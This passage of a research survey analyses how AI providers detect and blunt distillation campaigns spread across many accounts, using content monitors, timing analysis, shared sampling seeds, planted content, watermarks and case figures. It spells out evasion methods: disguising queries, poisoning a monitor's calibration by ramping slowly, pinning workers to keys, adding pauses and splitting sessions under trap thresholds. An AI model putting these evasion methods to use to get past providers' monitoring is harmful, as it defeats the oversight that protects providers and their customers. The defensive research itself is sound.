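A provider can look for a distributed campaign without considering accounts at all. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* takes a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and tests whether the window as a whole differs from past ordinary traffic. A sentence encoder, which works like SEAT's similarity encoder but on text, places queries with similar meanings close together. The detector then compares the window's queries x with past queries y by their maximum mean discrepancy,

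MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y),

where k measures the similarity of two queries and is near 1 for close ones and near 0 for distant ones. Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. Queries in an ordinary window also have an average similarity of 0.30, both to one another and to past queries, so the score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If many of the window's queries are about the same medical topics, their average similarity to one another might rise to 0.50, and the score would be 0.20.

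The detector needs no examples of attacks. Its threshold is set so that only 5% of comparisons between two ordinary batches exceed it. In tests on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. It caught 59% of the windows in which 75 of the 1,500 queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of those with 150 attack queries, and all of those with 375 or more. A version of PRADA adapted to the same windows caught only 18.9% of those with 75 attack queries and falsely flagged 7.3% of ordinary windows.

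Detection gets worse quickly as the attacker's share of queries falls because, apart from random noise, the score is proportional to the square of that share. A window with 5% attack queries scores 1/400 as high as one with only attack queries. The noise is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the window, so if the attacker's share halves, the provider needs a window about four times as large. To do equally well at a share of 0.5%, it would need about 150,000 queries.

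But ordinary traffic also changes over time, and a larger window makes those changes easier to detect. The ordinary windows in these tests came from the same collections as the reference queries, so the traffic had not changed between calibration and use. When Khilar ran this kind of test on successive weeks of real chat traffic, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 11.6%. After an alarm, the provider must still find out which accounts caused it.

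### Accounts that deviate in the same direction

Khilar's own monitor uses a similar encoder but summarises each account separately, then searches for a group of accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in the same way. The test data came from WildChat, and each scrambled network address was treated as one account. Khilar added 50 colluding accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, so none of them sent more than a typical user.

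The monitor examines one week at a time:

1. It turns each query into a list of numbers, then measures the account's queries against 300 random waves that run through the space of meanings. For each wave it adds up the values at the account's queries. Queries with similar meanings fall on similar parts of a wave and reinforce each other, while scattered ones mostly cancel.
2. It works out how far these sums ρ are from what an ordinary user would produce. For an account with n queries, the deviation is y = C^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n, where μ and C are the average and covariance for one ordinary query in the four preceding weeks.
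3. It subtracts the week's average deviation, scales every account's deviation to the same length, and compares all pairs of accounts. It then picks out the group whose deviations are best aligned.
4. It scores the group by how concentrated its queries are on a broad topic, relative to how many of them are near-duplicates.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks.

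Step 3 counters an obvious disguise, in which an attacker replaces half of each account's maths questions with prompts from real users. Each account's deviation is then only about half as large, but it still points towards maths. An ordinary student who asks only about chemistry may deviate much more, so a monitor that gives large deviations more weight would pick out the student. A monitor that compares directions can still find fifty accounts that all deviate towards maths.

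In step 5, the monitor has to use whole past weeks, because building artificial weeks by shuffling queries or accounts would destroy the homework groups and shared templates that the threshold must allow for. The weeks must also be recent. Thresholds that Khilar set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, although the target was 1%.

Khilar designed all of this on 24 weeks of traffic, then ran it once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks. The table compares the monitor with an earlier version that weighted accounts by the size of their deviations. The last column shows how many percentage points a small model gained on a test of school maths problems by learning from 3,000 queries of each campaign.

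| Campaign | Caught, weighting by size | Caught, comparing directions | Gain from 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated maths questions | 86% | 100% | 10.4 points |
| The same, with half the queries from real users | 0% | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Maths questions rewritten to sound like users | undetected | undetected | 4.4 points |
| Real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% | 2.2 points |

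The monitors caught the campaigns of generated questions in 86% to 100% of weeks across all the versions Khilar tried. The direction-based monitor caught the half-disguised campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the random draw, the encoder and how many accounts were in the window. Monitors that judged each account alone caught at most 1% of campaigns in the earlier weeks.

The false alarm rate was about 1.9%, nearly twice the target, and the false alarms occurred in only two or three of the 17 weeks. With so few weeks, the true rate could be quite different. The size-based version caught 21% of the half-disguised campaigns in the weeks used to design it but none in the new weeks, which shows how much a design can depend on the data its designer has seen.

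An alarm identifies some of the accounts in a campaign but rarely all of them. On the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the size-based version flagged were colluders, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign. An attacker could also choose which accounts get flagged. When Khilar concentrated the most distinctive queries in five accounts, the size-based version flagged those five and none of the other 45. The direction-based monitor still flagged about half of the other 45.

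### What an undetected campaign learns

No campaign that escaped all the detectors gained more than 4.4 points, or 42% of the 10.4 points that the easily detected campaign gained. The attacker had too few prompts that were both useful and typical of users. Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 maths problems in the style of real chat messages, but only 7.9% of the rewrites passed a classifier trained to tell them from real messages. Khilar then resampled the rewrites to resemble real prompts as closely as possible, which left the equivalent of only 151 different prompts.

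The 42% comes from a narrow experiment. The student model had 360 million parameters and solved 14 of the 400 test problems before training, and the 4.4-point gain amounts to about 18 more. Its training answers came from existing data sets and chat logs instead of a live model. The model that rewrote the prompts was also small, and a better one might have produced more usable prompts.

Disguising the queries also reduces the attacker's gains much less if the student model already has the skill. A slightly larger model, which could solve about a third of the problems, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and no more from 900. Mixing in ordinary prompts made no measurable difference. Khilar attributes this to the student needing to learn only the format of the answers. A company that distils a leading model is likely to start with a capable student, so disguise may reduce its gains less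 than it reduced the small model's.

Detection within a week can also be too late. At 1,640 queries a week, a campaign of generated questions normally triggered an alarm in its first week, but by then the small model would have gained 8.8 points. To prevent this, a provider has to check more than once a week, with less evidence each time.

### Where the content monitor fails

In these experiments, colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector both kept false alarms near the target and caught most campaigns. At a provider with 100,000 active accounts, 2.5% would be 2,500 accounts, so even a large campaign could fall below this level.

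In populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the 50 colluders taken together still scored above the threshold every time, but the monitor no longer picked them as its group because groups of ordinary users were better aligned. A version that scored up to 20 groups found 93% to 100% of undisguised campaigns in these populations. However, Khilar set that version's threshold using the test data, which a provider can't do. The best threshold a provider could have used gave 5% false alarms.

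An attacker can also corrupt the calibration by starting slowly. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test, so the monitor counted its queries as ordinary traffic. In the 17 later weeks, detection fell from 98% to 32% for the direction-based monitor and from 80% to 2% for the size-based version. A long history gives little protection, because if the threshold is the 99th percentile of 1,000 past scores, about eleven high scores from the campaign are enough to raise it.

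The provider could calibrate on weeks from before the campaign, but those weeks describe its current customers less well. When Khilar calibrated on earlier weeks, the size-based version's detection of a slow campaign recovered from 12% to 44%, and false alarms rose to 5.2%. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed copy of old calibration data alongside the recent data and checking how far the thresholds drift apart.

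The direction-based monitor mistakes harmless teams that evaluate models for distillers. When Khilar simulated a team running a standard set of maths problems, the monitor flagged the team every time if it used ten accounts and 34% of the time if it used three. Khilar had designed the group score to single out machine-generated questions, which rarely repeat, but questions written by people triggered it even more often. The monitor therefore detects any group that concentrates on a topic ordinary users seldom ask about, whatever the group's reason.

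The data differ from a provider's own in ways that could affect the results. WildChat contains conversations from a consumer chat service, where people type their own questions, while much API traffic comes from programs. Using a network address as an account can merge several users into one or split one user into several. Khilar also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week. An attacker could stay below that cutoff by sending nine a week from each account, and would need 183 accounts to send 1,640 queries in a week.

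The monitor did much better when the provider already knew part of the campaign. Starting from 30% of the colluders, Khilar added the 50 accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs and recovered 96% to 100% of all colluders in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. This assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which it rarely does, though it often knows a few of the accounts.

### Eight workers and forty keys

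In the timing study, the provider records only when each request arrived, when its answer finished and which key it used, not the content of the request. A key is an account's credential for the API, so here each key stands for one account.

Khilar gives the example of eight workers, which are programs running side by side, that share forty keys. Each worker waits for the whole answer to one request before sending the next. A shared counter assigns the keys in order, returning to key 1 after key 40. At most eight keys are busy at any moment, and they are usually neighbours on the list, so the busy stretch moves along the list as requests are sent. The provider doesn't know the order of the list, but it can work it out from which keys tend to be busy at the same time.

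The number of busy keys is also unusually steady. Let Xᵢ be the number of requests in progress on key i and N the total over all keys. Khilar measures steadiness by

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ).

For forty unrelated customers, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, so R is 1. If eight workers are each busy 80% of the time and pick among forty keys at random, N averages 6.4 and has a variance of 8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.28. The separate variances add up to about 6.27, so R is about 0.2. R is low because a worker that stops using one key soon starts a request on another, so the total barely changes.

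Other ways of choosing keys produce other patterns. If each worker goes through the list by itself, a request on one key usually follows the end of an answer on the key before it. The provider can also estimate the number of workers. For example, a group that sends two requests per second must have eight workers if each takes four seconds per request, including its pause. Khilar reports that in two live tests the estimate came within 0.4 of the true number for ten groups whose workers were always busy. In a third test, the estimate was about nine for a group of six workers that sent each request on two keys at once and kept the first answer.

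### From a few known accounts to the rest

Khilar mainly uses these patterns to start from a seed, a few accounts that the provider already has good reason to suspect, and rank all other accounts by how well their timing fits with the seed's. One score is high for accounts that are busy when the seed accounts are idle, another for accounts that start a request just after a seed account's answer ends, and a third for accounts that are busy at the same moments as the seed. To choose among the scores, the method hides each seed account in turn and checks which score ranks it highest.

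Khilar measured the quality of a ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the main live test, 742 keys, each limited to 15 requests a minute, sent requests to a small language model on one graphics processor. The table shows the AUC after 20 minutes for a seed of 20% of each group's accounts. Where there are two numbers, they are for different ways of dividing the work between the provider's two copies of the model.

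| How the client chooses a key | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| By a fixed rule that assigns each task to a key | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Two keys at once, keeping the first answer | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| A legitimate company spreading one queue over ten keys | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The next key whenever the provider refuses a request | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| The same key for 60 seconds, then another | 0.74 / 0.64 |
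| A shared counter, as in the example | 0.72 / 0.72 |

The shared counter does poorly because only neighbours on the list are active at the same time, so knowing a few keys does little to identify distant ones. The provider can find such a group without starting from known keys by searching all accounts for the moving pattern. In this live test, the search recovered all 40 keys in the right order.

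Even with a high AUC, a provider can wrongly flag many accounts. An AUC of 0.95 means that, on average, 5% of the unrelated accounts rank above a campaign account. That is about 35 accounts if there are about 700 unrelated ones, and 5,000 if there are 100,000. In an earlier test with 703 keys, Khilar took the 40 top-ranked keys for a campaign that used 40 keys at random. Of these, 72% belonged to the campaign, and the other 28% would have been innocent.

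The seed must also be reliable. In Khilar's test, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of the accounts in a seed were unrelated. Khilar suggests taking the seed from an alarm based on the content of queries or from payment records. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's statement that its detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1% and that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. If that rate applied to accounts, a million honest accounts could still produce up to 1,000 false seed accounts.

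### Real traffic and companies that share keys

To test the method outside a laboratory, Khilar used records from Chutes, a public service that runs language models. The records covered three hours, with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts in each. Khilar added simulated campaigns, developed the analysis on one hour, and ran the finished code once on each of the other two. Starting from a 20% seed, the AUC after 20 minutes was again 0.94 to 1.00 for the four kinds of client that had done best in the live test. At least 96% of randomly chosen groups of real accounts triggered no alarm.

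Searching without a seed worked much less well. Khilar predicted that the search would find an added shared-counter group among all accounts within the hour, but it did not do so in any of the three hours. Real accounts produced more chance patterns than the simulated users had. The estimated time needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a provider with 100,000 accounts would have to watch for many hours, and an attacker might finish before then.

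The search did find groups that nobody had added. In one hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Khilar tested whether the counts were too even by computing

χ² = Σ (nᵢ − n̄)² / n̄,

where nᵢ is an account's count and n̄ the average. If requests had gone to the 46 accounts at random, χ² would be about 45, with counts typically varying by about 14 either way. It was 0.89, which means they varied by about 2. A shared counter gives almost exactly this result. Khilar found a second group of 56 accounts by searching only the busier accounts in another hour, but decided on that search after the planned one had found nothing.

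Nobody outside these groups knows what they were for. On an open platform, a company may have legitimate reasons to spread work over several accounts, and its requests would show the same timing as a campaign's. Accounts in one billing organisation are already linked, so the difficult cases are resellers, services that combine several suppliers, and teams that share credentials. If there are ten such groups for every campaign, only one in eleven alarms raised without a seed account points to a campaign. Starting from an account flagged for extraction reduces this problem, but if that account belongs to a company wrongly accused of distillation, the method will find the rest of the company's accounts.

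### Testing a suspected link

A provider can also interfere slightly with a suspected group and see how it responds. In the content study, Khilar simulated the random slowdowns described earlier, over 12 weeks. The slowdowns exposed every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group, but also flagged between 82% and 98% of harmless teams that switch to backup accounts.

The timing study used a smaller and faster interference. For each answer, the provider secretly flips a coin and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker sends its next request through another account, that request also arrives later after heads. If 60% of the requests in the following second come from such workers, the average shift is about 90 milliseconds, and under Khilar's formula about 400 answers would be enough to distinguish it clearly from chance.

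Because the provider tosses the coins, it can check whether chance alone would explain the shift by shuffling the heads and tails many times and counting how often the shift is as large as the real one. In the live tests, this method linked separate halves of every group that changed keys with each request and did not pause between requests. It delayed requests by an average of 76 milliseconds across all users. But random pauses of two seconds between requests hid the link during a 36-minute test. The method also links an honest company's accounts, because its workers react to the delay in the same way.

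### What it costs to hide the timing

Khilar also tested attackers who know all the detectors. The classifier still recognised a shared counter in every test when they added random pauses of up to 30 seconds. But two seconds of pausing reduced the AUC of the seed-based ranking from at least 0.91 to 0.69, so the ranking is mainly useful against attackers who run standard software without trying to hide their timing.

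The reliable way to escape detection is to fix each worker to one key. The provider then sees several accounts, each run by one steady program. Honest customers with long batch jobs look the same, so no timing test can tell them apart. A relay that forwards requests steadily on randomly chosen accounts can escape in the same way. Khilar measured how much of the attacker's speed remains when each worker keeps to one key instead of rotating through 40. The ranges come from simulations against two different hours of Chutes traffic.

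| Workers | Limit per key | Speed kept by fixed workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 requests a minute | 98% to 106% |
| 8 | 3 requests a minute | 55% to 61% |
| 40 | 3 requests a minute | 83% to 87% |

A rough calculation reproduces the middle row. If each request takes 12 seconds including the pause, one worker can send five a minute, and eight workers rotating through 40 keys can send 40. If the workers are fixed to eight keys, each limited to three requests a minute, they can send at most 24, or 60% as many. With a limit of 15 a minute per key, they could still send all 40.

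A quota can therefore help a provider detect a campaign even if it doesn't stop it. Under a tight quota, attackers with few workers must either rotate keys, which leaves a pattern, or keep each worker on one key, which is slower. A detector that checks each account's content also pushes attackers to rotate. If it flags any account after 1,000 queries, a campaign of 100,000 queries needs 100 accounts. Eight workers would have to move to a new account at least 92 times, and each move can leave a trace in the timing. A single move is weak evidence, so timing helps most when workers return to the same accounts repeatedly.

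The quota must be lower than the rate at which one worker would otherwise send requests, which is five a minute in this example. Real limits are usually much looser, so fixing workers to keys would not slow an attacker down. A cap of three requests a minute would also hamper honest customers, though a provider might reserve it for new or suspicious accounts.

Attackers can also run more workers. A worker is only a small program, so running 40 costs little more than running eight unless the provider limits simultaneous requests or each worker needs its own network address. Some attackers evidently do this on a large scale. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

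## Experiments on making pooled answers less useful

Linking accounts works best when the provider already suspects a few of them, and a careful attacker may avoid raising suspicion. A provider can instead change its answers so that an attacker gains little by pooling them, which does not require knowing which accounts belong together.

### Answers that do not fit together

In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) built a defence of this kind for image encoders that companies offer through an API. A customer sends a picture and gets back a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers in one of the tested models. The customer then trains a small classifier on the vectors, for example to sort pictures of clothing. An attacker instead wants to copy the whole encoder.

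The defence, B4B, first estimates how much of the space of possible vectors an account has seen. It sorts vectors into 4,096 buckets, usually putting similar vectors in the same bucket, and calculates the share E of buckets that the account has filled. A customer with one task sends similar pictures and fills few buckets. In the tests, 50,000 queries for an ordinary task filled less than 30% of the buckets, while about 100,000 varied photographs from a large public collection filled 80%.

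B4B then adds random noise to the account's vectors. The noise has standard deviation

σ = λ · ((α/λ)^(E/β) − 1).

Dubiński and colleagues set λ to 0.000001, α to 1 and β to 0.8, so σ reaches 1 when the account has filled 80% of the buckets. At 30%, σ is about 0.0002, too little to matter in practice. At 76%, σ is about 0.5, and with that much noise the customers' classifiers did no better than guessing.

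An attacker could avoid the noise by opening several accounts and sending a narrow range of pictures through each. B4B therefore also transforms the vectors differently for each account, for example by shuffling the numbers into an order fixed for that account. A customer's classifier works equally well with any fixed order, but vectors from two accounts no longer match, so an attacker must convert them before training one copy on both.

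To do that, the attacker has to send some of the same pictures through both accounts and learn how one set of vectors corresponds to the other. Dubiński and colleagues simulated attackers who used 10,000 shared pictures for this. The table shows how accurately a classifier built on each encoder sorted small photographs into ten classes. Without B4B, the number of accounts makes no difference, so the same figure applies to every attacker with 100,000 queries.

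| Who sends the queries | Queries | Accuracy without B4B | Accuracy with B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, using the original encoder | One task | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker with 1 account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker with 1 account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker with 2 accounts | 2 × 50,000 | 68.1% | 39.6% |
| Attacker with 3 accounts | 3 × 33,300 | 68.1% | 33.9% |
| Attacker with 6 accounts | 6 × 16,700 | 68.1% | 26.6% |

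A second account more than tripled the copy's accuracy, but the accuracy was still far below what the attacker would have got without B4B. Further accounts reduced it, because each one spent 10,000 queries on the shared pictures. With ten accounts, no queries would be left for the attack itself. The decline occurred partly because the simulated attacker had only 100,000 queries in total. An attacker who can afford more queries pays for 10,000 extra ones per additional account, or $100 at one cent each, so B4B raises the identity cost by about that much.

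The transformation also gives weak protection by itself. The experiments in the table used affine transformations, which multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant. If the matrix loses no information and the vectors contain no noise, 2,049 suitable shared pictures give enough linear equations to undo the transformation exactly. The noise makes the conversion inexact. A transformation that turned the vectors into strings of zeros and ones was harder to undo, even with 10,000 shared pictures, but it reduced honest customers' accuracy from 90.4% to 88.8%.

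A cap of 1,000 queries per account would help here, because no account could send 2,049 shared pictures. But the cap would also be too low for the honest customers in these experiments, who sent whole data sets of up to about 73,000 pictures.

Attackers could also link their accounts in a chain, with each account sharing pictures only with the next. This avoids using one account as the reference for all the others, which would have to query every region of the space and would end up with noisy vectors. Dubiński and colleagues call the chain the least conspicuous method but dismiss it because the number of conversions would grow too fast. As they describe it, though, a chain needs only one new conversion per account, and the main difficulty is that errors add up along it.

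Dubiński and colleagues tuned B4B by hand for two image encoders. They warn that a stricter noise setting could hurt honest customers with more varied tasks. The method does not work for language models that answer in text, because a customer cannot use an answer whose words have been reordered.

### The same random numbers for every account

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so fifty accounts that ask the same question normally get fifty different answers. An attacker copying the model can learn from all of them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposed removing this benefit by giving the accounts the same random numbers.

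They call a defence lossless if, for every account, each answer has the same probabilities as it would from the undefended model and the answers are independent of one another. Nobody could then detect the defence from one account's answers, however many it collected.

The method groups queries by meaning into buckets. For each account, the provider counts how many queries have fallen into each bucket. The seed, a number that determines all the random choices in an answer, depends only on the bucket i and the account's count a for that bucket:

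seed = SG(i, a),

where SG is a secret function that never gives two different pairs the same seed. Suppose fifty accounts each ask their first question about adding fractions. All fifty get the same seed, and if they used the same words, they get the same answer. A customer who asks the question fifty times from one account gets fifty different seeds and fifty independent answers.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that takes no questions and only produces samples. If K accounts each request T samples, the copier normally gets KT different samples, but with shared seeds it gets only T. The usual bound on how much worse a student does on new data than on its training data is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. With 50 accounts, shared seeds therefore make the bound √50, or about seven, times larger.

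Diao and colleagues prove that when accounts ask questions, the bound depends on the number N of buckets that the copier's questions fall into. The bound shrinks like 1/√(NT) instead of 1/√(KT), with an added error that depends on how different the questions within a bucket are. This implies a benefit only if the copier has many more accounts than buckets, so it implies none against a copier with 100 accounts who wants a skill that covers 1,000 buckets.

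Diao and colleagues first tested the idea on image generators. They simulated 50 accounts that requested 20,000 pictures each and trained a small student model on the results. They measured quality by FID, a measure of distance between two sets of pictures, where lower is better. They also varied the strength of the defence by mixing shared noise with noise unique to each request, and by putting some requests into the wrong bucket.

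With no sharing, the student's FID against real photographs was 8.5. With 70% shared noise and 70% of requests deliberately put in the right bucket, it was slightly worse, at 9.2. It rose to 21.1 with both at 90%, and to 29.8 with both at 100%. The defence therefore does much damage only when nearly all the noise is shared and nearly all requests are in the right bucket. An honest user's pictures had an FID of 2.1.

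The tests on language models used a large model as the teacher. Diao and colleagues wrote ten versions of each question from collections of maths and programming problems, as if ten accounts had each sent one. In the defended setting, versions in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time. The table shows the share of test problems that each student solved.

| Test | Student model | Before distillation | After normal distillation | After distillation with shared seeds | Share of the gain lost |
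|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| School maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| Competition maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| Competition maths | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The copier still kept 56% to 81% of the gain. This is expected because the defence reduces what additional accounts contribute without reducing the value of one account's answers. The theorem does not explain the losses, because these tests had thousands of buckets and in effect only ten accounts.

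Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around the defence by keeping similar questions in one account, where the answers are independent, or by rewording them so that they fall into different buckets. They expect attackers to have trouble working out the buckets but offer no guarantee. However, an attacker who divides the work by topic ends up with accounts that each ask about a narrow topic, which may make them easier for a per-account monitor to notice.

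The term "lossless" also applies only to one account at a time. Two students who each ask for an essay on the same subject could receive identical essays without either seeing anything unusual. Researchers who evaluate a model from several accounts would get less varied answers than they think. Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer such users a separate way to query the model without shared seeds.

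### Planted content

A provider can also add material to its answers that wastes an attacker's queries. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, did this with true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories. They linked 1,500 such concepts into a network for each subject area. When a session looks suspicious, the provider adds to each answer a phrase that mentions one of these concepts. An attacker who chooses new questions from names in earlier answers then asks about that concept and receives an answer that mentions three more.

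In tests with medical, financial and legal questions, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original model by 6.2% on average. Dai and Dong report no loss of accuracy for legitimate users. The effect is smaller for attackers who write their questions in advance, because they do not follow the planted names.

Splitting the work also weakens the trap, which starts when a suspicion score passes 0.60. The score begins at 0.20, rises by up to 0.30 for a query's length and wording, and rises further with the number of queries in the session. With the published settings and an assumed budget of 1,000 queries, a session whose queries all look suspicious triggers the trap after about 143. An attacker who divided the 1,000 queries into eight equal sessions would not trigger it in any of them.

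A watermark avoids this problem because the provider can put it into every answer. It makes some words slightly more likely than others according to a secret key, and a student trained on enough of the text learns the same bias. *TextSeal* (2026) found that students trained on watermarked answers improved about as much as students trained on ordinary ones. A watermark therefore gives the provider evidence that someone copied the model, but does not make the copy worse. *Watermark Basins* (2026) develops a test for such copies that uses only their outputs, partly because an attack spread over many accounts may leave no suspicious stream of queries.

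### Changing every answer

Some defences make each answer less useful for training another model, the student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which words will make the student worse, and favours those words. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports that, on school maths problems, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40% when the original model's fell by 20%.

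That paper also showed how much this protection depends on the attacker's query budget. The altered answers often repeated themselves, and deleting the repetitions before training recovered much of the loss. When the attacker also repeated questions, doubling the number of queries from 5,231 to 10,462, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings. Under a cap of 1,000 queries per account, the attacker would need 11 accounts instead of 6.

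*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the more general objection that the collected answers only have to be good enough to get the student started, because a copier can then continue training it by rewarding correct answers. The paper found that defense settings strong enough to weaken the copy usually also damaged the original model significantly.

Providers can also withhold the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, which is especially valuable for training. This makes every account's answers less useful to an attacker, however many accounts they have, but honest customers lose the reasoning too. Two companies have reported results from measuring their own defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and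 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. Anthropic told Reuters, as The Straits Times reported, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

### Worse answers for suspects

A provider can spare honest customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) changes the style of answers to malicious queries and leaves other answers unmodified. In its tests, student models trained on the restyled answers performed worse. But the provider again has to know which queries are malicious, which is difficult when an attacker uses many accounts.

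In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended this approach in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They asked providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the suggested changes include limiting the depth of reasoning and varying the style. Providers can also send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. Providers may already do some of this. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects a distillation attempt.

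Secrecy helps because a visible refusal can show attackers what a detector reacts to, as it did with Blacklight. But the advisory itself says that the campaigns run quality checks to detect countermeasures. A wrongly suspected customer probably doesn't, and so may be less likely than the attacker to notice them.

Even an accurate detector can affect many honest customers. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that finds them all but also flags 0.1% of honest accounts would flag about 1,000 honest ones. About half of the accounts receiving worse answers would then belong to honest customers.

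Some honest customers are at much higher risk than others. A team that evaluates models, which Khilar's monitor would mistake for a distiller, could unknowingly test a weaker model and publish wrong results about the original. A relay's customers would also get worse answers, although many may not know that their requests pass through someone else's accounts. Khilar recommends human review before a provider acts on an alarm. Review matters more for secret changes than for bans, because a banned customer knows about the ban and can complain.

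## Reported campaigns against deployed models

Three large providers have accused outsiders of trying to copy their models on a large scale. Some of their disclosures include both the number of requests and the number of accounts, which gives a rough idea of how many requests each account sent on average.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is normally one request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published that September, makes new accusations against all three in its section on distillation, and also accuses Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

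OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the attempt involved 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* cites a February NBC News report of over 100,000 requests in one campaign against Google's Gemini.

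The table lists these campaigns. The last two columns are simple divisions, and a dash marks a figure missing from the companies' statements or the press coverage of them.

| Provider | Accused | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | announced February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | – |
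| Google | – | announced February 2026 | over 100,000 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 | about 13 |
| Anthropic | Alibaba, in total | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | Alibaba, at its peak | one day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 | about 860 |
| Anthropic | Moonshot, in total | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | – | – | – |
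| Anthropic | Moonshot, relayed customer requests | ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 6 |
| Anthropic | Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | ten days, June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | about 2,800 | about 280 |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | partly people linked to Moonshot | July 24–25, 2026 | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 | about 2 |

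Alibaba used 3,500 accounts at the peak of its campaign, and more than that in total over the three months. Anthropic describes two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts. The average per account was therefore lower than the 43,000 exchanges obtained by dividing all 151 million by 3,500.

According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in late June of the "largest known distillation attack". The September total covers May to July, so it probably includes some of the same exchanges, and adding the two figures would count those twice.

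Exchanges per account also varied within each campaign, which the averages don't show. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million of the February exchanges to Moonshot, which used "hundreds" of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account, five times the overall average. Zhipu's figure could be higher too. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days, and if the 273 accounts sent all of them, they averaged about 11,000 each.

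The total per account is more reliable than the daily rate, which assumes that every account was active throughout the campaign. That is unlikely if Anthropic was banning some of them. If each of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts had lasted only one day, about 540 would have been active each day, and each would have sent 56 requests.

### What the averages imply for caps

If each account could send only 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500, and Zhipu would have needed about 770 instead of 273. But Moonshot could have sent its 30,000 relayed requests a day through 300 accounts, and it already had 5,380. The cap also would not have affected the average user in OpenAI's case, who sent four requests in two days. Many ordinary customers would have noticed a cap low enough to slow these last two campaigns.

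Real request caps are much looser than 100 a day. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,000 requests per minute for some models. At that rate, one account could send 1.44 million requests a day, so three accounts could have sent everything Alibaba sent at its peak. The average account in that campaign sent one request every 100 seconds.

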